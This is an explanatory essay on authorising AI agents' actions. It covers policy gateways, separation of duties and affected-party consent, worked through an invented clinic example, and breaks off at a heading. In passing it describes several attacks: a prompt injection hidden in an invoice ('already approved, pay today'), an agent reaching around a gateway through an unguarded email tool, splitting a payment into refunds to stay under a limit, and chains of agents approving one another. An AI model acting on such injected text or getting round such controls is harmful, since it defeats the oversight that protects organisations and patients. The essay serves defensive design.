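# Separation of duties and affected-party consent in authorising AI agents' actions

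## What has to be true before an agent's action is allowed

Authorisation is the decision whether a party may perform a given action on a given resource, such as a bank account or a patient's file. Organisations have long required more than the owner's permission. Under separation of duties, no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive action, so the clerk who enters a payment does not also release it. Under consent rules, the person affected by an action must agree to it. AI agents are systems built around a language model that plan a task and carry it out by calling software tools. They make both requirements harder to enforce, because one agent can enter and release a payment within seconds, and can send out a file about someone who has never heard of the agent.

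In an invented example, a clinic's practice manager asks its administrative agent to pay an £8,000 supplier invoice and to send a patient's mobility assessment to an outside equipment supplier. The effects, meaning the changes the agent's actions make outside the agent, are a posted payment and a disclosed record. The clinic has permitted both kinds of effect in advance through standing grants. One grant lets the agent pay suppliers on an approved list up to £10,000 per invoice, and the other lets it share records with equipment suppliers under contract. Both grants are in force, and both jobs fall within them.

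### From tool call to ledger

The agent reads the invoice and produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, here the payee, the amount of £8,000 and the invoice number. Nothing outside the agent has changed yet. The call goes to a gateway in front of the payment system. This gateway is the enforcement point, the component that carries out or withholds the effect. It passes the details to a policy engine, software that checks them against the clinic's rules and returns a decision. If the decision is to allow the payment, the gateway submits it and a new line appears in the clinic's ledger. That line is the effect, and the decision to allow it is its admission. Technical papers usually call the gateway the policy enforcement point and the policy engine the policy decision point.

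Saha's *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (2026), an Internet-Draft that is still a work in progress and not a standard, specifies an exchange of this kind. The engine makes a durable record before it returns a permit, and the gateway then reports the outcome exactly once, so a crash between the two steps leaves a record of an intended payment with no result. The sample request is a transfer much like the clinic's, with a payee, an amount and a one-line rationale that a user wanted an invoice settled. The engine must treat the arguments as untrusted input and must not let the caller's own label for the request's origin change the verdict.

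The older zero-trust design from the US standards body NIST places the gateway between a user and a resource. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves it to the tool call, where it can stop an agent with lawful access to data from sending a message or moving funds. The clinic's agent has to read the mobility assessment to do its job, but permission to read it does not include permission to send it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), a design for organisations that share data, also evaluates the agent at every action instead of checking a credential once on entry.

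The model should not decide whether a payment is allowed, because it receives both the invoice and the manager's instructions as text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. The model may therefore treat a line hidden in the invoice, such as "already approved, pay today", as an instruction. In live tests, attackers have talked a model into requesting transfers it should have refused. David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

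Tallam (2026) points out in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* that even with perfect protection against injected text, someone must still decide whether each party has a right to the data and to the combined result. For example, a perfectly obedient agent would still send the patient's assessment, because the practice manager told it to.

All of this depends on the agent having no way around the gateway. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists this condition, called complete mediation, among the assumptions behind its safety proofs. It is easy to break by accident. If the clinic puts its gateway in front of a "share record" function but leaves the agent an ordinary email tool, the agent can email the assessment as an attachment. The rule therefore has to apply to the effect, here sharing the record, whichever tool produces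 it.

### Who the parties are

Five roles matter, and each answers a different question.

| Role | Question | The £8,000 payment | The mobility assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Who asked for this? | Practice manager | Practice manager |
| Agent | What is about to act, and who controls it? | The administrative agent, run by the clinic | The same agent |
| Owner | Who may decide on the use of the resource? | The clinic, for its account | The clinic, for its record system |
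| Approver | Who in the organisation holds authority over this effect? | Anyone on the finance roster, the practice manager included | The records lead |
| Affected party | Whose interests change? | The supplier and the clinic | The patient |

The agent has its own row because it should not be mistaken for the person who instructed it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires an agent to have its own identity and to act only under a user's delegation. It borrows three parties from contract law: the delegator, who assigns a duty; the delegate, who performs it; and the obligee, who is entitled to the performance. The scheme fits the payment well, since the supplier is owed money, but it has no separate place for someone who is merely affected by the act, such as the patient whose file is sent off-site.

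The word "owner" can also mislead here. *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, an older formal treatment, defines the owner of a data object as the agent who may create usage policies for it. By that definition the clinic owns the record system, but its power to set rules for its files does not entitle it to speak for the patient, whom the assessment is about. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with people who send agents to act on their online accounts, similarly separates the question of whether the account holder has a protectable interest in using an agent at all from the question of whether that agent meets the requirements that protect counterparties and affected third parties.

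One person can hold several roles. The practice manager asked for the payment, issued the standing grant on the clinic's behalf and sits on the finance roster, so she can answer three of the five questions alone. Overlap is sometimes harmless. If the patient herself had asked the agent to send her assessment, she would be both requester and affected party, and her request might well count as consent. Whether an overlap is harmful depends on why the questions are separate, so the policy has to record roles separately from the people who hold them.

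### The general rule

The engine admits an effect only if a live grant covers it and every further predicate that the domain policy attaches to that class of effect is true. A predicate is a condition that is true or false of the proposed effect, for example that someone other than the requester has approved it. The domain policy is the rulebook of one field or organisation, here the clinic's finance and records rules. For a proposed effect *e* whose class carries *n* such predicates:

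admit(*e*) = granted(*e*) ∧ p₁(*e*) ∧ p₂(*e*) ∧ … ∧ pₙ(*e*)

The sign ∧ means "and". For an order of printer paper, *n* may be zero, so the grant is enough. For a large payment, the finance rules might add an independent approval, and for releasing an assessment, the records rules might add the patient's consent.

The terms are joined by "and" because they protect different people, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of another. If the finance lead approves a payment to a firm that is not on the approved list, the payment has an approval but no grant, and the engine refuses it until someone entitled to act for the owner extends the grant. In the assessment example, the clinic's grant covers the disclosure, but countersignatures from clinic staff cannot turn the clinic's permission into the affected party's consent. A scoring scheme that let a strong approval offset a missing consent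 would remove that party's protection.

Saha builds part of the same logic into the order of the checks. The engine denies any type of action for which it has no policy, and nobody may ask a human to approve an action whose parameters already break the rules. In an example from Zhu and Wang, a task may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The payment, amount, mandate and delivery receipt all check out, but the provider's records show that the agent has received an administrator's credential with access to outside networks. The credential stays locked away because it fails a separate test of what the agent may now use.

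When conditions are joined this way, an extra predicate can only shrink the set of effects that the engine admits, so the records lead can add a consent condition without first studying the finance rules. Ibrahim and Li rely on this property when they apply their agent rules conjunctively with an organisation's existing decisions, which leaves the old policy's meaning intact. The drawback is that every added condition is one more that can be unmet on a busy day. If the clinic wants to accept alternatives, such as consent from the patient or from someone with legal authority to act for her, the "or" belongs inside the consent predicate, because an "or" between predicates would let one party's agreement substitute for another's.

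*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) defines authorisation as authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L), where T is the tool call, P is a signed "passport" listing the agent's capabilities and limits, Π is a set of policy rules, D is the decision and L is a signed log entry. The algorithm checks that the passport is active, that it lists the capability, that a policy exists for that capability, and that the agent's level of verification is high enough. It then applies the rules, each of which is a ground for refusal. Any failure returns a denial, so the call is allowed only if it passes every step.

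The function suits the clinic's second job less well. Its rules depend only on the arguments of the call and the limits in the passport. The patient's consent appears in neither unless the agent writes it into the arguments, and the agent's entry is not evidence that she agreed. Uchibeke concedes that a rule combining a manager's approval with facts about the account would need a richer rule language or a composition of policies.

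### Allow, deny, hold or refer

A yes-or-no check handles unresolved conditions badly. The engine may find that a condition holds, that it has failed (the patient refused), or that it is unresolved, because no one has asked her or the consent register is not responding. If every condition holds, the engine allows the action. If any condition has failed, it denies the action without asking an approver, even if other conditions are unresolved. If none has failed but at least one is unresolved, the action waits. The engine can hold it until the condition is met, for example when the clinic has written to the patient and is waiting for her reply, or refer it to a person whose decision is needed, such as the finance lead.

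In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) calls the same four outcomes Permit, Deny, Hold and Escalate. After a Hold or Escalate, the action can run only if a later decision is Permit. In his example, a trading agent with standing permission to place orders of up to $10,000 proposes an $8,000 order. The engine holds it because a compliance clearance specific to that order has not arrived. If someone grants the clearance and then withdraws it before the order executes, the decision becomes Deny, although the agent's standing permission has not changed. Unlike Uchibeke's function, Shajari's takes approvals and similar facts as a separate input. He tested the design only in a trading prototype with a simulated broker, so the paper provides clear terms but no evidence about clinics.

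Uchibeke's algorithm has three outcomes, including ESCALATE for any action that needs approval. The reference software, operated by a company Uchibeke founded, does not yet implement ESCALATE, and organisations that need it build it into their own applications. This leaves a gap in separation of duties. The algorithm as printed does not close it, because it escalates whenever the passport carries an "approval required" flag and has no step in which a granted approval changes the outcome. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the missing mechanism, which stores pending approvals, notifies the higher authority, and suspends the agent until that authority replies.

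The outcome "approve" has different meanings in different systems. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), it means that the action still needs someone's approval. In *POLAR* (2026), a system that screens tool calls for actions it cannot reverse, APPROVE means that the call may go ahead. If an engineer connected the two systems by matching outcome names, a payment that AOS had held for approval would go through.

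Who is asked to confirm also matters. One of *POLAR*'s policies searches the user's recent messages for words of agreement and, if it finds none, asks the user to confirm. At the clinic the user is the practice manager, so when she typed "yes" the software would treat the disclosure as confirmed, though nobody had spoken to the patient.

Missing evidence must never count as permission. Otherwise, someone could get an action allowed by losing the evidence against it, and a broken consent register would make every patient appear to have consented. Zhu and Wang therefore treat missing or ambiguous evidence as indeterminate, never as implied permission. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) sends the action to review when the authoritative policy decision is unavailable. Saha asks for the engine to record whether evidence was verified, contradicted the claim or could not be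 reached, because contradictory evidence calls for a refusal and unreachable evidence calls for a repair.

A patient may wait longer for a wheelchair because a server is down. That delay is a fair objection to a policy that denies requests outright whenever an answer is missing, and it is the best argument for having "hold" and "refer" as options. It does not justify guessing what the patient would have said. If the clinic needs a faster route for urgent cases, it can write one into the policy, with its own conditions.

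A gate can follow this rule and still allow actions it should block if the policy attaches the wrong predicates. Suppose the finance rules require only that someone on the roster approve the £8,000 payment. The practice manager, who requested the payment and issued the grant for it, approves it herself. Every predicate is true, so the payment goes through even though one person controlled every step. Suppose also that the records rules require a live grant and the records lead's approval, but not the patient's consent. Both are in place, so the gateway releases the patient's assessment with the clinic's permission but not hers, and she finds out when the equipment supplier rings.

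## Deciding which actions need a second party or an affected person's consent

The manager's self-approved payment and the disclosure the patient never heard about were both allowed because the clinic had set the wrong conditions for authorising them, and each needs a different fix.

Separation of duties protects the organisation from one party's mistake or dishonesty. According to NIST, whose explanation is reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, the rule addresses the abuse of privileges people legitimately hold and makes wrongdoing harder without an accomplice. It also catches honest errors, since a second person who opens the £8,000 invoice may notice that the clinic already paid it in March.

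Consent protects a person's say over what others do to her. Suppose the practice manager and the records lead both approve sending the patient's mobility assessment to the supplier. They have checked the supplier's contract, the address and the file, and have made no mistake. The patient refuses because her former husband works in the supplier's office. A third manager's approval would not replace her consent, and she does not have to show that anyone made a mistake.

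Consent is just as poor a substitute for a second check. Even if the patient agrees to the disclosure, the agent could still attach someone else's file. A supplier gains from being paid £8,000 twice, so its consent would not prevent the duplicate payment.

### Five questions for each class of effect

The clinic can work out which conditions it needs by asking five questions about each class of effect when it writes its policy.

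The list of people an action affects has to include those outside the request, who are easy to miss. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-source agent that connects to its user's messages, files and accounts. The paper uses the term "asymmetric consent" for cases where one account holder enables the agent and many other people feel the results. In one example, an employee connects OpenClaw to a shared team workspace and asks for a summary and some follow-up messages. The agent stays within that employee's permissions, but it collates colleagues' comments, schedules and working relationships, perhaps without their knowledge. In another, a student tells a laboratory's shared agent about a medical appointment on Friday, and the information may later affect its answer when a second student asks who is free.

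Jin et al. argue from examples like these, without evidence from the affected colleagues. They show that the requester's permission cannot substitute for everyone else's, but not that everyone in a shared workspace should have a veto. They ask for "meaningful awareness, voice, or recourse", any of which can fall short of consent.

Agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, does not fill the gap. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) starts from the standard American definition, in which a principal agrees that an agent may change the principal's legal relations with third parties. That agreement does not require the third party's consent, and the patient is not even the third party here, because the agent deals with the equipment supplier. Desai and Riedl find that computer science has neglected the duty of loyalty and propose adding it to the values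 that developers train into agents. That would help the clinic more than the patient, because an agent loyal to the clinic would still send her file.

One test of whether an action needs approval is whether anyone can undo its consequences, even if the software has an "undo" button. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the report of a three-day workshop of thirty experts, describes an agent that shares its user's address with a restaurant while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries elsewhere, but the first restaurant still has the address. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) suggest sorting actions into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones, with stronger checks beforehand where repair is harder. If staff can correct a mistake before it hurts anyone, there is seldom a good reason to stop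 work and ask.

The size of an effect has to be judged from the position of whoever bears it. Moving a meeting by an hour is trivial for the clinic but serious for a colleague who arranged childcare around it. Actions with small effects should usually need only the agent's standing permission, because people who must approve everything stop reading what they approve. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of cookie banners, which were meant to produce informed consent but have produced habit instead. They leave open where the threshold for asking should lie. For money, the threshold should apply to a running total as well as to each payment. Otherwise an agent with a £1,000 limit can pay out £8,100 without approval by making nine refunds of £900.

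The law may require a second party's approval or the affected person's consent, leave the choice to the organisation, or compel the action itself. If the law requires consent, a clinic must obtain it however small or reversible the action's effect is. If a valid court order compels the clinic to hand over a patient's file, the patient's refusal cannot stop it, so it makes no sense to make the handover conditional on consent.

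Consent is a realistic requirement only if the clinic can reach the affected person in time, she can understand the request and refuse it, and the clinic is willing to accept a refusal. Otherwise, the requirement will either block the work permanently or become a formality.

An effect needs a second party when one person's error or fraud could cause a loss that is large or hard to reverse. It needs the affected person's consent when it falls on a particular person, it either matters to that person or cannot be undone, and the law permits a refusal that the organisation would honour. Some effects need both a second party and consent.

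### What the law and control standards require

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a catalogue of controls that is binding on US federal agencies and that many other organisations adopt voluntarily. Its separation-of-duties control, AC-5, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it wants to separate and to define system access rights that support the separation, according to the copy of the text in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*. The control is in the baselines for moderate-impact and high-impact systems.

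AC-5 doesn't specify which duties to separate, so the clinic must decide whether an £8,000 payment needs two people and document its decision. NIST's discussion gives examples, such as keeping staff who administer access controls away from audit functions. NIST also warns that violations can span several systems, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense page shows. This warning is relevant to agents, which may have separate accounts in the purchasing and payment systems and appear in each as a permitted user.

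A related control, AC-3(2), requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before they run, and again the organisation chooses which commands. Under the guidance in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response. NIST's August 2025 update does not list AC-5 among its changes. NIST has separately proposed sets of controls tailored to AI, with use cases that include single agents and multi-agent systems.

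Two US financial-reporting laws also require internal controls without setting a sum above which two people must sign. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the securities regulator to maintain accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's general or specific authorisation. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. Companies often separate duties to satisfy both sections. The clinic's standing grant is close to a general authorisation, and an approval is close to a specific one. A small private clinic in Britain falls outside both statutes, so its two-person rule has to come from its own finance policy.

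For personal data, the main text in Europe is Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in its own version. It lists six lawful bases for using personal data:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a public task
- legitimate interests that the person's own interests do not override

Britain added a further lawful basis for processing personal data in 2025, covering a short list of recognised purposes such as preventing crime. Health data also needs a separate condition under Article 9 of the GDPR, one of which covers the provision of care. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ranks no basis above the others. According to *ICO guidance*, a summary by the law firm RPC, the ICO's view is that the choice depends on the purpose and the relationship with the individual.

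Under the HIPAA privacy rule in the US, whether a provider needs a patient's written authorisation to disclose her health information depends on the purpose. The provider may disclose it without authorisation for treatment, payment or its own operations, and in certain cases for public health and law enforcement. The rule requires authorisation for most marketing, for the sale of health information and for most uses of psychotherapy notes. An American clinic could therefore generally send the assessment to an equipment supplier fitting the patient's wheelchair, but it would need her written authorisation if the supplier wanted the file to advertise scooters to her.

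These laws set a minimum, and a domain policy may ask for more. HIPAA's privacy rule expressly lets a provider seek consent for treatment disclosures that do not legally need it. A British clinic can likewise rely on a lawful basis other than consent for sending the assessment and still require the patient's agreement before it sends anything. The policy should then record the lawful basis and the consent condition separately. Otherwise a later editor may see that the law does not require consent and delete a protection that the clinic chose to add.

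### When consent is the wrong condition

A consent condition gives the affected person a veto, and some legitimate acts should not be subject to anyone's veto. A patient who owes the clinic £600 could block every reminder by declining to receive it. A supplier who forged an invoice could block the report to the bank, and asking for his consent would warn him that the clinic had noticed. WiredGov's *Consent is not the ‘silver bullet’ for GDPR compliance*, a reposted ICO statement, gives similar real cases: councils process council tax records, banks share data to prevent fraud and insurers handle claims, all on a basis other than consent.

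An organisation can abuse this argument, because every refusal inconveniences someone. Requiring consent is far more suitable when a refusal mainly affects the person refusing than when it mainly affects others. A patient who keeps her assessment private waits longer for the equipment or arranges it herself, whereas a debtor who refuses the reminder leaves the clinic unpaid. Some cases are mixed. If a patient with an infectious disease refuses to let the clinic warn the people she has been in contact with, public health law has to settle the matter.

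Consent can also be the wrong legal basis. The ICO's *When is consent appropriate?* lists three situations in which it may be inappropriate: the organisation would go ahead on another basis anyway, it makes consent a precondition of its service, or it holds power over the person, as employers and public authorities do. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reports the regulator's example of a credit card company that asks customers whether it may send their details to a credit reference agency. The question is misleading because the company sends the details even if a customer says no, on the basis of its legitimate interests.

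The clinic should therefore attach a consent condition to its policy only if it will accept the engine returning "deny" when the patient refuses. If it would find another way to send the file after a refusal, it should not ask for her consent and should instead tell her plainly what it is going to do.

Consent is also harder to obtain when an action affects many people. A message summarising a staff meeting may affect a dozen, and requiring consent from all of them will mostly cause delay. Jenkins and colleagues discuss group consent and negotiation for agents that act for several parties, but they leave open whose consent should govern when an action affects bystanders.

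### Notice, objection, delay and remedy

When consent does not fit, the affected person can still have some protection. Four measures are available, and each fails in its own way.

Notice tells the person what the agent will do or has done. It takes little effort and gives the person no control, which is why NIST lists privacy notice and consent as separate controls in its catalogue. Its main value is making other protections usable, since nobody can challenge an action they never learn about. In the fraud case, even notice has to wait, because early notice would tip off the supplier.

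With a right to object, the action goes ahead unless the person objects. That suits a small change affecting someone who reads her messages. It doesn't suit the mobility assessment, because the patient's silence might mean only that the letter went to an old address. An objection is also weaker than a refusal of consent. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, a person may object to processing based on a public task or legitimate interests, but the organisation may continue if it shows compelling legitimate grounds. The organisation must always stop on objection only when the processing is for direct marketing.

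A delay postpones an action's effect for a fixed period so that someone can catch an error. This helps when an agent acts faster than people can check its work. For example, holding a payment until four o'clock gives the finance lead a chance to see it. But a delay doesn't give affected people a chance to object unless they are notified.

A remedy reverses, corrects or compensates for an action after it has happened. This works well for payments, because the clinic can recover an overpayment, but not for disclosures, because it cannot make the supplier's staff forget what they have read. The remedy also has to be available in practice, and the published record on agents contains little evidence that it usually is.

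Shi and DiFranzo looked for contestability, among other functions, in 63 public sources about agents released since 2020. Of these, 46 were research papers and 17 were other items, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Each source had to describe a system that does more than answer in text, and give enough detail about the components between the model and the outside world. One coder marked each function as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable. Contestability counted as present only if the source described a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain review or a remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

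| What the source describes | Present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A route to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

Nearly half of the sources clearly acknowledged that agents affect outsiders, but only one clearly described what an outsider could do about it. That source was a general work on designing AI that people can contest and did not concern an agent in operation. The 28 partial cases suggest that writers often mention feedback or review without saying who reviews what.

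The counts measure what a reader can find in public, and Shi and DiFranzo note that undisclosed controls may exist. Researchers testing whether an agent can book flights have no particular reason to describe a complaints desk, and a company may put its complaints procedure in its terms of service. Shi and DiFranzo chose the sources deliberately and report no check by a second coder, so the exact figures could change, but a few disputed codes would not close the gap between 30 and 1.

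A clinic that relies on a later remedy instead of consent has to set up that remedy. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving each action an identifier that the affected person can quote, naming whoever reviews the challenge, and keeping the evidence long enough for the person to discover what happened. The person should not need access to the agent's console or the original instruction. The clinic can check these things before it turns the agent on.

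### Six effects at the clinic

The table applies the five questions to the clinic's two jobs and to four others its agent might take on. The last column shows what the policy should require in addition to a live standing grant.

| Effect | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | How large is it? | What does the law fix? | Can the person be asked? | Added condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an £8,000 supplier invoice | The clinic, if the invoice is false or a duplicate | Only if the supplier returns the money | Large for the clinic | No general two-person rule | The supplier's agreement would prove nothing | A second party |
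| Send a mobility assessment to an equipment supplier | The patient | No | Large for the patient | It may permit disclosure without consent | Yes, and the clinic will accept a refusal | The patient's consent, and the records lead's approval |
| Refund £60 for a cancelled appointment | The clinic | Usually, with a new invoice | Small, unless repeated | The patient may be owed the money | She asked for it | None, up to a daily total; a second party above it |
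| Move a colleague's meeting in a shared calendar | The colleague and her guests | Yes, until people act on the new time | Usually small | Usually nothing | Yes, within the day | Notice and a chance to object |
| Send a staff dismissal notice | The employee | Only in part | Very large for the employee | Employment law governs grounds and procedure | She can be heard, but has no veto | A second party, after a hearing, with an appeal |
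| Report a suspected forged invoice to the bank | The supplier under suspicion | Only in part | Large for the supplier | It can permit a report without consent | No, asking would warn him | A second party, with a route to correct errors |

The law gives the clinic the most discretion in the assessment row, and the clinic has chosen to require more than the law does. It asks for the patient's consent because the disclosure is permanent, she would bear most of the harm from a refusal, and she can be reached by phone. The clinic still requires the records lead's approval because the patient cannot tell whether the agent has attached the right file.

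The calendar row illustrates Shi and DiFranzo's point that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. For a change to next week's meeting, messaging the colleague and giving her a day to object should be enough. If the meeting starts in an hour, she may not read the message until it is over, so the agent should ask her first.

The dismissal notice is the clearest case of an action that gravely affects a person but cannot depend on her consent, because an employer that needed it could never dismiss anyone who wanted to stay. Her consent would also be suspect. The ICO's *What is valid consent* requires that people be able to refuse without detriment, and an employee who fears for her job can hardly do that. A second manager with the power to stop the notice protects her against one manager's grudge or mistake but does not speak for her, so she also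 needs a hearing beforehand and an appeal afterwards.

The fraud report is the hardest row to get right because waiting for a second party takes time. If the forged payment will clear at noon and the only other reviewer is at lunch, waiting protects the suspect, but the clinic may lose the money. NIST's caution about dual authorisation concerns public and environmental safety, but the same trade-off arises here. An urgent route could let one named person send the report at once and require a colleague to review it the same day. If the suspicion is wrong, the clinic must correct the report with the bank and tell the supplier what it did.

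## Requiring separation of duties

The clinic requires a second party to approve the £8,000 invoice before its agent pays it. To enforce this, the policy engine has to work out from its records who took each step and whether those parties count as separate. Security researchers have designed tests for this since the 1970s. Most of these tests compare users and assume that two accounts belong to two people, an assumption that is unsafe when some accounts belong to agents.

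### Two keys and two clerks

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes separation of privilege among its design principles for secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the two keys can go to different holders. These holders may be "distinct programs, organizations, or individuals", so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the lock (quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog, *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, 2005).

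That list includes programs, so the principle has always allowed software to hold a key. But a single deception must not be enough to obtain both keys. If a line hidden in an invoice fools both the agent that enters payments and the agent that checks them, the second agent adds no protection against that line.

Clark and Wilson applied the idea to business in 1987. They argued that security research had concentrated on military secrecy and neglected the accuracy of commercial records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting six months after their paper, sums up their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through a program that keeps the records consistent.

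*Commercial Security*, a page of notes on the University of Cambridge's computer science site, illustrates separation of duties with a stockroom. An employee who both enters new stock and checks stock out could take some and adjust both entries. The books would still balance, so nobody would notice. Giving the two tasks to different people is meant to prevent this kind of undetected fraud.

By the 1990s, "separation of duties" had several meanings and, according to Simon and Zurko (1997), no single accepted one. Their paper, *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, added a history-based version that depends on what each person has already done. Policy writers have to choose between these meanings, because one can allow an action on an invoice that another forbids.

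### Static and dynamic separation

Suppose paying an invoice takes two permissions, one to enter the payment and one to release it. Under static separation, nobody may hold both. The clinic checks this when it grants permissions, so the engine doesn't need to check it again when an invoice arrives.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define the general policy as requiring at least a certain number of users to cooperate before they have every permission a sensitive task needs. If *N* is the set of *n* permissions and *k* is the minimum number of people, the rule is:

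for every group *G* with fewer than *k* people, perms(*G*) ⊉ *N*

Here perms(*G*) means every permission that at least one member of the group holds, and ⊉ means "does not include all of". For the invoice, *N* is {enter, release} and *k* is 2.

*n* and *k* need not be equal. If the clinic adds a third permission, to put a supplier on the approved list, *n* becomes 3. If *k* stays at 2, one clerk may add suppliers and enter invoices as long as someone else releases the money. That clerk could invent a supplier, enter its invoice and hope that a busy colleague releases the payment. Setting *k* to 3 prevents this arrangement, because no two people may then hold all three permissions between them.

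Most organisations assign permissions through roles and enforce static separation by declaring two roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may belong to both. Everyone can comply with this rule and the policy it is meant to enforce can still fail. Suppose the clinic makes "invoice clerk" and "payment releaser" exclusive, but also has a "system administrator" role that carries both permissions. The administrator can then pay an invoice alone without belonging to two exclusive roles.

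Dynamic separation lets people hold both permissions but stops them from using both on the same item:

for every item *x* and every conflicting pair of steps (*s*, *t*), performer(*s*, *x*) ≠ performer(*t*, *x*)

The practice manager may enter invoice 117 and release invoice 118, which the receptionist entered, but she may not release 117. This rule suits a small clinic, where three people have to cover for each other during holidays. Nash and Poland describe a dynamic policy from commercial practice. The US government's computer security criteria of the time could not express it, although a widely used product for financial transactions did enforce a separation of duties.

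To allow this flexibility, the engine needs to keep a history for each instance of a task, as Li, Bizri and Tripunitara explain in the 2004 version of *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. The clinic also has to decide what makes two entries the same item. If the practice manager can delete invoice 117 and enter it again as 121, the history starts afresh, so the engine should track each invoice by supplier and the supplier's own reference number. Splitting one invoice into several small payments is a related trick that needs its own condition.

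In much role-based software, "dynamic" separation of duties means only that nobody may have both roles active in one login session. The practice manager could enter the invoice, log out, log in under the other role and release it. The clinic's rule should therefore bar whoever enters an item from releasing it, even in a later session.

### Why account names prove little

An ordinary engine evaluates the dynamic rule by comparing two account names. The clinic's agent has its own account, as Ibrahim and Li recommend, so that the log shows which steps the agent took. The practice manager tells the agent to enter the £8,000 payment, then releases it herself. The check passes because the entry is under the agent's name and the release is under hers, although one person decided everything.

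Adding more agents makes the record look better without adding an independent check. The administrative agent could pass the invoice to a sub-agent, a helper it starts for this one job, and the sub-agent could enter the payment. A third agent, "invoice-checker", which the practice manager set up last month, could then approve it. The log would show three names, but all three agents would be following the practice manager's instructions.

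*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) says that formal separation becomes self-approval when agents can approve one another. It also reports that Microsoft advises cloud customers to use several agents at compliance boundaries, such as one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. That design may well catch mistakes, but it separates duties in Clark and Wilson's sense only if the person who controls the preparing agent cannot also control the validating one.

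### Comparing controlling parties

The repair is to apply both rules to the parties behind the accounts. Let *C*(*a*) be the set of parties who can, acting alone, direct, replace or reconfigure whoever uses account *a*. For a person's own account, that set contains only the person. For an agent, it contains everyone who can change its instructions, swap its model, issue its credentials or tell it what to do. A sub-agent inherits the controlling parties of the agent that started it. The dynamic rule becomes:

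for every item *x* and every conflicting pair of steps (*s*, *t*), *C*(performer(*s*, *x*)) ∩ *C*(performer(*t*, *x*)) = ∅

The sign ∩ gives the parties that appear in both sets, and ∅ means that there are none. The static rule changes in the same way. The clinic adds up the permissions of every account that any member of a group controls, instead of the permissions that the people in the group hold. If a group smaller than *k* has all of *N* in its total, the rule has failed.

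| Who enters the £8,000 payment | Who releases it | Do the names differ? | Who controls both? | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative agent | Practice manager | Yes | Practice manager | No |
| Sub-agent | Invoice-checker | Yes | Practice manager | No |
| Administrative agent | Finance lead | Yes | Nobody | Yes |
| Administrative agent | Finance lead's own agent | Yes | Nobody, if the practice manager cannot change that agent | Yes |

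In the last row, different parties control the two steps, but the finance rules must still specify whether the finance lead may delegate her approval to software. If they don't cover this, the agent has no authority to approve and the engine should refuse the payment.

The clinic as an organisation controls both the practice manager's agent and the finance lead's, so if "controlling party" meant the clinic, no internal approval would satisfy the rule. For an internal control, the engine should attribute each agent to the individual who can direct it. Attributing agents to organisations makes sense when the two sides are separate bodies, such as the clinic and its outside accountants.

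An IT contractor with administrator rights over every agent causes a similar difficulty. He belongs to every set, so every pair of agents fails the test. They should fail, because he could make one agent enter a payment and another release it. The clinic can fix this by requiring a second person for any change to an agent's instructions or credentials. The contractor then drops out of the sets because he can no longer act alone.

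A receptionist who releases a payment because the practice manager told her to is still somewhat more separate from the manager than an agent would be. She can refuse, report the request or ask for it in writing, and she will have to answer for her own signature. An agent can also refuse, but only until someone edits its instructions. Because junior staff do take orders, a cautious clinic could still bar people from approving payments for their own line manager, if it has enough eligible approvers.

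The engine also needs a register showing who controls each account. The clinic should fill it from the actual administrator rights, because an agent's own statement about who controls it is unverified. If an agent has no entry, the engine can't tell whether the condition is met, so it holds the payment.

The register should also account for recent changes of control. If the practice manager writes the invoice-checker's instructions on Monday and hands the agent over to the finance lead on Tuesday, the agent is still following the practice manager's instructions. The register should keep listing the practice manager until the finance lead has reviewed and reissued them.

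### Testing whether the second party is needed

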